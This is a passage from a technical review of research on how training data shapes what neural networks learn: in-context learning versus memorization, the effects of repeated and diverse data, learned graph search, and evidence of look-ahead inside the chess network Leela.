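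Clusters alone weren't enough for in-context learning, which also depended on the number of characters. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and mirrored copies brought it to 12,800. Each character is rarer in a larger set, but that doesn't fully explain the effect, because networks trained on 1,600 characters learned the labels more slowly than those trained on fewer, even after the same number of exposures to each character. This result fits Nguyen and Reddy's later account of a race between two circuits, since a longer list takes longer to memorize.

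Chan and colleagues imitated changing meanings by giving each character several possible labels and picking one at random for each sequence. The correct label could then be inferred only from the sequence. In-context learning grew stronger as the number of labels per character increased.

In-context learning also improved when the researchers used 20 different drawings of each character instead of a single image. This surprised them because the variation makes both in-context learning and memorization harder, but it hurt memorization more. The result is compatible with the finding by Singh and colleagues that in-context learning lasted when the example and the question showed the same drawing. Singh and colleagues kept the variation between sequences that makes labels harder to memorize, and removed only the variation within a sequence that makes it harder to match the question to the example.

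### Why a Zipf distribution can support both kinds of learning

In these experiments all characters were equally common, and no network kept both kinds of learning. Language models have both, so Chan and colleagues tried a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the item with rank x is proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 0, all items are equally common, and a larger α concentrates the data on fewer items.

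With 12,800 characters and α = 1, the most common character makes up 10% of the data and the top ten make up 29%. These appear often enough for a network to memorize their labels. The other 12,790 characters make up 71% of the data, but the one ranked 5,000th appears about once in 50,000 draws. For characters this rare, the network does better by reading the label from the sequence. At α = 3, three characters make up 97% of the data, so memorizing their labels is almost enough.

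The experiment matched this reasoning. At α = 0 the transformer learned only from context, and as α increased it lost this ability and memorized the common characters. At α = 1 it did both well, although it never memorized the rare characters at any α. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipf distribution with α close to 1, but the researchers caution that the best value may depend on the training setup. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, never learned from context when trained on the same kind of sequences, so the right data weren't sufficient.

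### What later work confirmed and corrected

The tradeoff between in-context and in-weights learning may be partly temporary. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) confirms that burstiness improves in-context learning of image labels. But it reports that burstiness slowed in-weights learning only early in training, and that in-weights learning ended at the same level regardless of burstiness. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), networks trained with more burstiness tended to skip an early phase of memorizing pairs in their weights, which supports the original finding.

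For text, burstiness turned out to combine two quantities. Suppose a passage contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) measured how often a word recurs like this (frequency) and how often the same word follows it again (reliability). They trained 60 small language models on artificial text with different values of the two. Induction heads copy the earlier continuation, which is useful only if it is usually right. These heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability 0.9, but not when the values were reversed, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

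The boundary they fitted is reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378). By this formula, induction heads need a reliability of about 37% when the frequency is 10%, and about 89% when it is 1%. A Zipf distribution mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, induction heads formed only in text that had both a Zipf distribution and categories of similar words. When frequency and reliability were both 90%, neither property made a difference, as long as each word depended on the one before it.

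Related examples can also be too common. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four language models, training them further on narrower tasks such as translation. Each training input contained a few solved examples. When these were random, the models gradually lost the ability to use a closely related example. When they were always similar to the question, the models did worse on questions without a close match and copied somewhat more from irrelevant examples. If every example is relevant, training does not reward a model for checking relevance. Mixing random and similar examples, sometimes within the same input, preserved the ability to use a close match and the ability to answer without one. The bursty image sequences from 2022 already included unrelated examples, because five of the eight examples showed other characters.

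### How repetition speeds up attention

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) uses a single mathematical model to study repetition within an input and repetition across training. The model reads T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the answer depends only on the last token. The model must learn to attend to that token and to turn it into the answer. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the last token gets only 1/T of it and learning is slow. Once the model has learned a little about how to turn the token into the answer, attending to that token lowers the loss more. Better attention then speeds up the rest of that learning, and the loss drops suddenly after a long plateau.

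If the relevant token appears B times in an input of T tokens, its copies together get B/T of the initial attention. The plateau's length is proportional to T√d/B, so doubling the number of copies halves it. In a two-layer transformer trained on a more realistic version of the task, doubling the copies shortened the plateau by about 43%.

To study repetition across training, the researchers replaced the relevant token with one fixed token in a fraction p of the inputs. The model learns to handle this token first, which teaches it where to attend for all the others. This shortens the plateau by a factor of about √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about 4 for d = 64 and p = 0.5, even for inputs without the repeated token. But the advantage is temporary, because the model then learns the remaining directions more slowly. Real transformers may also overfit the repeated data.

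### When repetition harms and when it helps

Earlier evidence from language models was less favorable. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of which appeared only once. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of training, a model with 800 million weights performed about as well as one with 340 million.

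Repeated training data harmed copying much more than general performance. The researchers measured copying by giving models an input that repeated the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book 11 times. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data, at the most harmful number of repetitions, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size, although their overall loss matched that of models only about 1.15 times smaller. Induction heads also became weaker.

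The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repetitions. A large set repeated a few times did little harm, and so did a tiny set repeated very often. The damage peaked when the model had almost completely memorized the repeated text. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that storing the text then takes up much of the network's capacity, but they didn't test this directly.

Arithmetic gave a different picture. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million. The score is how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 the transformer recognizes. After about a billion training examples, including repeats, the average results were:

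| Distinct examples | Average times each was seen | Divisors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,050 | 21 |
| 5 million | 210 | 38 |
| 25 million | 42 | 62 |
| 50 million | 21 | 60 |
| 100 million | 10.5 | 37 |
| Unlimited | About 1 | 27 |

Transformers learned multiplication modulo 67 only when their training examples were repeated. Each was trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats. Of the 25 transformers given 50 million distinct examples, 7 reached 99% accuracy. None of the 30 trained without repeats did, and their average accuracy was 3%. Those given 10 million or fewer distinct examples overfitted.

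Repeating only a small part of the data also helped. In the divisor task, Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of all training examples from a random set of 50,000, so each example in that set appeared about 3,000 times in 600 million training examples. With 100 million distinct examples in total, the score rose from 27 to 69. Choosing the repeated examples by their content instead of at random brought little or no improvement.

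The length of training doesn't explain the conflict with the language-model results, because both studies compared networks after equal amounts of training. One difference is that language models already learn to copy from fresh text, so repetition helps them less, whereas multiplication networks trained only on fresh examples did no better than chance. Another is probably the amount of repeated data to store. In the language-model experiment, 0.1% of training was 100 million tokens of text, far more to store than 50,000 pairs of numbers. Arithmetic networks also did worse when their entire dataset was small enough to overfit.

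In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the speedup. In one of their tasks, the input is a list of 20 entries, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of six of them. The network isn't told which six. A two-layer network learned the task in 1,500 steps when every step used 16,384 of the 1,048,576 possible lists. When every step used all the lists, it needed more than 2,000 steps and roughly 100 times as much computation.

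They attribute this to chance correlations in small samples. In a random sample of N lists, these correlations are typically about 1/√N in size, or 1/128 for 16,384 lists, while the full set has none. Early in training, the network can use them to enlarge its second-layer weights. Larger weights there pass a stronger error signal back to the first layer, which has to find the six entries.

Two interventions support this account. Training on a small set with random labels gave about the same speedup as training with real labels, so the patterns don't need to contain anything about the task. Adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers removed much of the advantage of small sets. The account also explains why Charton and Kempe gained so little from choosing which examples to repeat. It doesn't explain why their transformers failed when each batch contained only repeated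 or only fresh examples. Mixing the two isn't a general requirement, because Liu and colleagues successfully trained networks on a small set first and a larger one later. Several of their tasks still needed the larger set for good generalization.

Repetition has also helped in fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion weights on long written solutions. For a fixed amount of training, making more passes over fewer solutions worked better than using more solutions. Repetition helped even when the solutions were incorrect, and incorrect solutions often worked as well as correct ones or better.

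Skills learned this way may be fragile. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), one model trained for an average of 7.7 passes over 579 correct solutions to arithmetic puzzles. It lost nearly all its accuracy within 20 updates of later, unrelated training. Another model, trained about once on each of 6,400 solutions, kept its accuracy. The two sets came from different sources, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. It led the researchers to test repetition directly.

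### Several images for each number

Variation within an item can also shorten the delay before a network learns a rule. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, on addition modulo 23. Handwritten letters from A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Each model saw two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. The researchers trained it on 90% of the number pairs and tested it on the rest.

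With one image per letter, the model memorized the training pairs and began to generalize only much later. It used the same kind of angle addition that Nanda and colleagues had found in a transformer. With four images per letter, the delay was much shorter, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose before the model had finished fitting the training pairs. This is probably because two numbers can now appear as 4 × 4 = 16 different pairs of images, which makes each combination harder to memorize without changing the rule for adding the numbers.

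More variation also makes the letters harder to recognize. With 256 images per letter, the basic one-layer model never generalized, and widening it didn't help. Adding a feed-forward layer before the attention layer raised accuracy on unseen pairs to 94%. The extra layer grouped drawings of the same letter, so the attention layer could work with numbers instead of raw images. Variation therefore favors the rule only if the network can first recognize what the examples have in common.

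### A wider range has diminishing returns

Training on a wider range of cases helps a network perform outside that range, but the benefit may grow more slowly than the range. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained eight-layer transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay. The delays ranged from 0 to a maximum of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 tokens. They then tested longer delays without making the input longer, so the distances were new but the positions were not.

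Training on a wider range of delays increased total accuracy on longer delays, but less than proportionally. As an invented example, suppose a network trained on delays up to 10 can also copy over 10 longer delays, and one trained on delays up to 50 can copy over 25 longer delays. The second network generalizes further, but its gain relative to its training range is half as large.

In the regression experiment by Goddard and colleagues, transformers trained on a wide enough range of tasks solved tasks across the whole task space. Nevermann and Gros found no such jump for copying, although they don't rule out a minimum range below which networks can't generalize. Widening the range also added more distinct distances, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of a wider range from the effect of more distances.

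The network's design also mattered. Many transformers receive explicit information about each token's position. In another test, with training delays from 15 to 25, all the transformers copied accurately over the distances they had trained on. Over new distances, those without explicit position information copied best, and those with rotary encoding, the most common way to provide it in large language models, did worst.

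### When more diversity leads to more memorization

More diversity can even increase memorization. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to generate three-dimensional objects, using datasets of equal size with 16, 32, 64 or 100 classes, such as chairs or cars. They measured memorization by checking whether generated shapes were closer to the training shapes than held-out real shapes were. Memorization increased moderately with the number of classes, while shape quality was about the same with 32, 64 and 100 classes.

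An earlier study found that diversity reduced memorization in image generators, but it used at most 2,000 images from a dataset with only ten classes. Pu and colleagues consider their data more realistic.

The likely explanation is that adding classes leaves fewer examples of each. In a dataset of 50,000 objects, the average class has 3,125 objects if there are 16 classes, but 500 if there are 100. With fewer chairs, for example, a model has less evidence of how chairs vary, and it can fit the data by storing individual chairs. Pu and colleagues give this explanation for a related result, that more specific labels and descriptions also increased memorization, but they don't test it for the number of classes.

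However, having fewer examples per item doesn't always cause memorization. In the regression experiment by Raventós and colleagues, adding tasks left fewer sequences per task, yet the transformer learned the general method. One method solves every task in that experiment, so training on each task helps the network solve the others, and no sequence appeared twice. In shape generation, the network can learn little about how chairs vary from seeing cars, and it sees the same objects many times during training.

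Diversity is therefore most likely to help when the items share a rule and the network gets enough examples to learn it. If each item has its own pattern, the total amount of data has to grow with the number of items. In the 3D experiments, a larger dataset reduced memorization. Rotating each training shape by a random multiple of 90°, which adds variation without adding classes, also reduced it, but the model then needed 350,000 training steps instead of 200,000 to reach similar quality.

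## What training data makes a network search instead of taking shortcuts?

A network is most likely to learn to search when its training data contain many problems that shortcuts get wrong but the network can solve by searching. If nearly all the problems are easy, a shortcut is enough to fit them. If many are too hard for the network, training can strengthen a shortcut instead of removing it. Most of the evidence comes from the task of finding paths in graphs, where researchers know the correct procedure and can easily name the shortcuts.

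A graph is a set of points joined by links. A path is a series of links from one point to another. The distance between two points is the number of links on the shortest path, and the diameter is the longest such distance, leaving out pairs with no path between them. A chain of ten points has a diameter of 9, and so does a graph made of two separate chains of ten.

### Naive, star-shaped and balanced graphs

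In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way links between points, along with a start and a goal. They trained the transformers to name the next point on a path to the goal without writing out intermediate steps.

They measured a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, the number of steps a search must go from the start before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Suppose one branch runs S → B → C → D → E, where S is the start and E is the goal, and the other runs S → F → G → H → I and stops. Both branches are four links long, so the lookahead is 4. If the second branch ended at F, the lookahead would be 1, however far away the goal was.

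The researchers generated training graphs in three ways:

- **Naive:** The points stand in a line, and each receives links from one to four randomly chosen earlier points. The start and the goal are also random.
- **Star:** Several chains of equal length lead away from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them.
- **Balanced:** Every lookahead is equally likely. A chain of the chosen length leads from the start to the goal, and the wrong branches from the start are at least as long.

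Long wrong branches alone don't rule out shortcuts. In a star graph, every point except the start has exactly one incoming link, so a network could follow the links backward from the goal without having to choose between them. Saparov and colleagues therefore added a chain leading into the start of their balanced graphs, and extra points with random links to and from the others.

Each transformer had six layers and trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 points. The one trained on naive graphs did poorly at larger lookaheads, even some that occurred in its training data, such as 5. The one trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. Only the transformer trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. Learning followed a similar pattern when the researchers wrote each link as an if-then sentence with invented words, so that the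 task became finding the next step of a proof.

The naive method failed because it produced too few hard problems. It can generate any loop-free graph in which no point has more than four incoming links, but the lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially less likely. The balanced data had about 44 million examples for each lookahead from 1 to 20, out of 883 million in total.

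### How the trained transformer searches

Saparov and colleagues found that the transformer searches from every point at once. For each point, it stores a set of points that can be reached from there. In each layer, attention picks a point at the edge of this set, copies that point's own set and merges the two. In the example above, suppose each point's set initially contains only the next point:

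| | Set stored for B | Set stored for F |
|---|---|---|
| At first | C | G |
| After one merge | C, D | G, H |
| After two merges | C, D, E | G, H, I |

The first merge adds C's set to B's, and the second adds D's. The goal E is now in B's set but not in F's, so the answer is B. On longer chains, two merges can cover four steps and three can cover eight, because the copied sets have grown too. This is learned search, since the transformer works out where each possible step leads before it chooses one. It does the same work for points that don't affect the choice.

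To check this account, the researchers altered attention weights one at a time on 2,000 graphs. They also replaced individual points in the input to see what information each important weight depended on. They counted a graph as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried information from the whole path to the final answer. Merging explained almost all the graphs for the trained transformers but not for an untrained one. The trained transformers may still use other methods, including shortcuts, alongside merging on some graphs.

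A transformer trained only on problems with lookaheads up to 12 could also solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no longer ones. This is probably because many of its merges combined smaller sets than were available. Its six layers could cover 12 steps without the largest possible merges, so training didn't reward them.

Larger graphs remained difficult even with balanced data. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. In graphs with up to 31 points, larger transformers did not reliably need less training. Letting the transformers write out their steps made the task easier, so three layers were enough. But these transformers also struggled more as the graphs grew, and larger ones needed much more computation to learn the task.

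### When hard examples strengthen a shortcut

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to tell which points in an undirected graph are connected. The transformers could do this in random graphs but not in graphs made of two separate chains. The researchers attribute the failure to training graphs that were too hard.

They first worked out how the number of layers limits which graphs a network can solve. They analyzed a simplified transformer that has no feed-forward layers and stores each layer's output next to the earlier ones instead of adding it to them. They proved that with L layers, it can solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L (3 for one layer, 9 for two and 27 for three), but not every graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1. The second proof assumes that no weight is negative, but networks trained without that restriction had the same limit. They were more than 99% accurate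 on pairs of nodes within the limit and unreliable beyond it. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

The reach triples because each layer combines three copies of what the network has stored. Suppose the network has stored, for each point, all points up to m steps away. Attention can match two points whose sets overlap, and these can be up to 2m steps apart. Copying the second point's set adds another m steps. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and for every point paired with itself, and 0 elsewhere. An entry of A^k is above zero exactly when the two points are at most k steps apart, and a layer turns A^m into A^m · A^m · A^m = A^(3m).

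Two layers are therefore just enough for a chain of ten points, numbered 1 to 10. After the first layer, the set for point 1 contains points 1 to 4, and the set for point 7 contains points 4 to 10. Both contain point 4, so the second layer can match point 1 with point 7 and copy its set, which extends to point 10. Sets from separate chains never overlap, so the network was capable of solving the two-chain test but hadn't learned to do it.

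The weights of the trained networks split into two parts. One part passes information only along links and computes the powers of A. The other part, the shortcut, counts each point's links but ignores which points they join.

Early in training, both parts grow, because both help with connected pairs that are close together. After that, the training graphs determine whether the shortcut survives. Let D be the amount by which strengthening the shortcut slightly would raise a pair's score, and let p be the probability of "connected" that the network currently gives the pair. The loss then changes in proportion to

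(sum of D over unconnected pairs) − (sum of D × (1 − p)/p over connected pairs)

Training weakens the shortcut if the result is positive and strengthens it if the result is negative. The factor (1 − p)/p is about 0.01 for a connected pair that the network already gets right with p = 0.99, but 99 for a connected pair with p = 0.01. If D is the same for all pairs, one connected pair with p = 0.01 offsets 99 unconnected pairs.

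Training on connected points that are too far apart for the network to link encourages a shortcut. For example, a one-layer network can't connect the ends of a five-point chain by following links, because they are four steps apart. But the whole graph is connected, so a shortcut that raises every pair's score makes no mistakes on it and lowers the loss. A graph with two separate, densely linked groups encourages the network to follow links instead, because that solves the graph, while the shortcut wrongly connects the two groups.

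Ye and colleagues had trained their two-layer transformers on a billion 20-point graphs in which each pair of points had an 8% chance of being linked. Some of these sparse graphs had diameters above 9. When the researchers removed those graphs, ordinary two-layer transformers solved the two chains and generalized to two dense groups. With the same kind of restriction, the weights of the simplified one-layer network contained almost none of the shortcut. The network still solved the chains perfectly even when a small share of the training graphs exceeded the diameter limit, as long as the link-following part made up more than about 90% of its weights by the researchers' measure.

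Training graphs can also be too easy. The researchers trained one-layer networks, which have a diameter limit of 3, on graphs with a maximum diameter of 2, 3 or 4. Networks trained with a maximum of 2 handled short test chains but not longer ones, while those trained with a maximum of 4 struggled with both. A maximum of 3 worked best overall, so the training data need graphs at the limit.

This may explain why adding layers hadn't helped with the two-chain test. The training graphs were probably too easy for the deeper transformers. Graphs beyond the limit can't have caused these transformers to fail, because no distance in a graph of 20 points can exceed 19, and the limit for three layers is 27.

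### Matching difficulty to what the network can do

Saparov and colleagues got networks to search by adding hard problems to the training data, while Ye and colleagues did it by removing them. These results are compatible, because hard problems keep a network from relying on shortcuts only if it can solve them by searching. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer transformer could solve all its training problems this way. Even if its first layer only reads the links, the five merges in the remaining layers can cover up to 32 steps, and the largest lookahead in training was 20. The network in Ye and colleagues' experiment had two layers, which were too few to search some of the training graphs.

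The tasks also differ in how much a shortcut helps on hard examples. When two connected points are too far apart for the network to handle, "connected" is still the right answer, so a rule that predicts "connected" too often gets these examples right. In a balanced graph, the right and wrong branches look alike for many steps, so a simple rule helps little. No experiment has varied both the difficulty and the usefulness of the shortcut on one task, so this explanation is an inference from separate studies.

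A network can fail to learn a solution that it is able to represent. Saparov and colleagues' transformers often failed on larger graphs although they had eight layers. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, had much more success by raising the difficulty in small steps. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights, to name the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. The first stage had lookaheads up to 8, the second up to 16, and so on. The model moved to the next stage when it got 98% of recent problems right, and every stage still included easier problems.

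Trained this way, the model reached 98% accuracy on new problems with lookaheads up to 256. With the same computation, a model trained on the full range from the start stayed at about 45%. For maximum lookaheads between 96 and 128, both methods worked, but training in stages needed less computation. When the lookahead rose by 64 per stage instead of 8, progress stopped at 128.

Model size also helped in this experiment, unlike in the earlier one. Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the progress of three Pythia models to estimate the largest lookahead each could eventually learn. The estimates were 51 for the model with 410 million weights, 82 for the one with 1.4 billion and 235 for the one with 2.8 billion. With equal computation, the 1.4-billion-weight model reached a lookahead of 63 if it started from its language training but only 23 if it started from random weights.

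However, a lookahead of 256 in these proofs is easier than it would be in a balanced graph. The deepest problems had only two branches, and the model could in principle trace the right one backward from the goal without facing a choice. With the same computation, the model reached a lookahead of 128 with two branches, but only 72 when the researchers allowed three and 64 when they allowed four.

Theoretical work also supports training in stages. According to *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a transformer that trains first on trees one level deep and then on trees with two levels learns a search that also works on deeper trees. After the first stage alone, the transformer doesn't reliably step back from a dead end below the top level, something one-level trees never require.

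### Running the same layer more often

An ordinary transformer has separate weights for each layer, so a rule learned in one layer doesn't automatically carry over to the next. A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, and researchers can increase the number of loops after training. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one with three loops on graphs made of separate four-point chains. With six loops, it correctly identified the connections in a graph of two separate 16-point chains. With fewer loops it missed some connections, and with more it wrongly connected the two chains.

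The false connections come from parts of the training graphs that three loops couldn't resolve. After t loops, the network outputs a mixture of two tables. One contains information spread along the links, and the other has the same value for every pair. The weight on the first table is γ^((3^t − 1)/2), where γ is a number the network learns. If the training loops can't spread information completely through the training graphs, the network lowers its loss by setting γ slightly below 1.

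Suppose the first table has a weight of 99% after the three training loops. The exponent is 13 for three loops and 364 for six, which is 28 times as large, so the weight after six loops is 0.99²⁸, or about 75%. After eight loops it is 8%, and the output is nearly the same for every pair. An error that hardly matters during training can therefore ruin the answer when the network runs for longer. Yang and colleagues found that training with more loops makes γ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that work, but it can make training slower.

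The proof covers only a very simple network with linear attention, but it shows a second way that unsolved parts of the training problems can distort an otherwise correct rule.

### Learning to search from one graph

The training data may not need to include many different graphs if the network's design already provides most of the procedure. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied transformers that write out a depth-first search, which follows links to unvisited points until it reaches a dead end, then steps back and tries another branch.

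Two attention layers are enough for this. The first layer records which point came before each one in the input. In the second layer, one attention head gives a high score to every point that the current point links to, and subtracts that score from the points already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the point the search came from. Suppose the search came from A to B, and B also links to C, which has been visited, and D, which has not. D gets the highest score and A the second highest, so the search moves to D. It would return to A only if D had also been visited.

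Ma and Sojoudi proved that a network can learn the second layer by training on a single graph whose points they relabeled in every possible way. In this graph, a chain leads to a central point from which several dead ends branch off. The training sequence visits every dead end, returning to the center after each one, and then steps back along the chain. Relabeling prevents the network from memorizing which labels follow each other. The learned rule works on every directed graph with the same number of points, including graphs with loops. In an experiment with 16 points, the network eventually chose a correct step in all 64,325 situations taken from 300 random graphs.

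This is the same kind of result as learning linear regression from four well-chosen tasks. In both cases, the researchers knew the right procedure in advance. Ma and Sojoudi built the first layer by hand, fixed parts of the second and chose special starting weights, so the training data had little left to determine.

The two-layer network also doesn't look ahead. It moves to any unvisited neighbor and detects dead ends only by reaching them, so the search takes place in the written steps rather than inside the network. Ma and Sojoudi constructed deeper networks that check before each step whether the goal is within reach. A network with k layers can check 1 + 2^(k − 3) steps ahead, or 9 steps with six layers, but they set these weights by hand and didn't show that training would find them.

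### Learning a map instead of a search

A network can also answer path questions correctly on new cases without searching. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained each transformer on one fixed graph. Each input named two points, and the transformer had to say whether a path led from the first to the second. The input didn't list the graph's links, so the transformer had to store what it learned about the graph in its weights. The researchers held back some pairs of points for testing.

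The transformers did very well on grid graphs, in which links lead only to the next point along each dimension. In a two-dimensional grid, each point has two coordinates, and a path leads from one point to another exactly when neither coordinate gets smaller. For example, there is a path from (2, 3) to (5, 3), but not to (5, 2). A transformer that learns the coordinates can tell whether a path exists between any two points by comparing them. Roy and Saparov didn't look for coordinates inside the transformers, but the results fit this explanation. Grids with more dimensions were harder to learn, and larger transformers did better on two-dimensional grids.

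A single chain is a one-dimensional grid, and the transformers learned it easily. They had trouble with graphs made of many separate chains. With ten chains, accuracy on the test pairs rose with the number of points, from about 60% for 50 points to 80% for 100 and nearly 100% for 200 or more. At least two thirds of the test pairs had no path from the first point to the second, so always answering "no" would have scored higher than 60%. Making the transformers larger didn't improve accuracy on these graphs.

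The number of dimensions alone can't explain why separate chains are hard. Roy and Saparov suggest they are hard because they don't fit into a space with few dimensions, but two coordinates are enough for any number of chains. For example, A → B → C can go at (1, 11), (2, 12) and (3, 13), and D → E → F at (11, 1), (12, 2) and (13, 3). Both coordinates rise along each chain, while moving from one chain to the other always raises one coordinate and lowers the other.

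Their other explanation, too few examples of connected points, fits better. With 50 points in ten chains, each point has a path to or from only four others. With 200 points, each has a path to or from 19 others, so the training pairs give much more information about its place in the chain. This resembles the result for single tasks, where more examples of the same rule favor learning the rule over memorizing the examples.

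Whether the graph stays the same across problems affects what a network learns. When the graph is fixed, the network can store a map of it in its weights and doesn't need to search. Saparov and colleagues used a different graph for every problem, so a stored map would have been useless.

### Reaching a goal without weighing outcomes

The path-finding transformer of Saparov and colleagues has some features of goal-directed computation. Its input includes a goal, and it selects a step because that step leads to the goal. But the goal is given with each problem, so the transformer doesn't need to form one or keep it from one problem to the next. Ye and colleagues' networks have no goal, since they only output which points are connected.

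None of these networks has to rank outcomes, whereas a chess-playing network must evaluate positions and account for the opponent's replies. Ma and Sojoudi point out that their look-ahead only tests whether the goal is within reach, and that practical reasoning often involves uncertain steps, subgoals and constraints that can be relaxed for a penalty. In Saparov and colleagues' task, even path length doesn't matter, so if one branch reaches the goal in three steps and another in ten, the first step of either is correct.

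## Do trained networks look ahead or pursue goals, and what in training leads to it?

Some trained networks look ahead. The chess network Leela represents moves it could play later and uses them to choose its next move. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban works out routes for the boxes before it pushes them. It is less clear what in their training led to this, because the researchers who looked inside these networks didn't compare networks trained on different data. The evidence on goals is mostly about behavior. Varying a small share of the training levels in a video game can change which goal an agent appears to pursue, but this doesn't show whether the network represents a goal.

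### Future moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. Given a position, it assigns each legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers. Without the search program, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores for each square.

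A chess network might play well by using good rules of thumb, without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a smaller version of it doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The first move gives away a knight, so it is good only because of the rook move that follows.

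Their first test used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from a different input. They changed one detail of each position, such as a single piece, so that Leela's choice of move changed but the smaller network's output hardly did. Then they ran Leela on the original position and, for one square in one layer, inserted the activity from the changed position. If this made Leela less likely to choose the correct move, the square held information that Leela needed.

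Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

The second test traced how this information moves. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. This link is one of about 1.5 million attention values the network computes for each position. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 values to zero all at once.

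Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information away from the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. In the example, this would leave the rook's move to h4 in place but block the information that it gives checkmate.

Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model that reads information from a network's internal activity, to predict the third move. It was 92% accurate, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. This result shows only that the information is present, but the interventions show that Leela uses it.

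The puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, so Leela may still rely on rules of thumb in ordinary positions. The selection also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before selection, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares several.

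In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than for a random network. The mechanism also depended on the kind of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move went to a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

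Cruz also examined 609 puzzles for alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made Leela choose the other. We would expect this if the network considers both lines, but it isn't conclusive, because a network that used a rule of thumb to give the second line's first move a good score would also switch to it once the first line looked worse.

### When Leela finds the right move and drops it

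Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to the activity after each layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer favored the correct move but the final output was a different one. Leela solved 23,601 other puzzles that passed the same filters.

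Leela's look-ahead also worked in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. However, 87% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela replaced a correct check or capture with a quiet move. Its last layers increasingly favored protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

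To test whether this preference caused the errors, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activity near the end of the network so that Leela put less weight on the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led Leela to solve 519 that it had failed before and fail 129 that it had solved. Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the shift does more than recover solutions it had already found, and probably makes it play more boldly in general.

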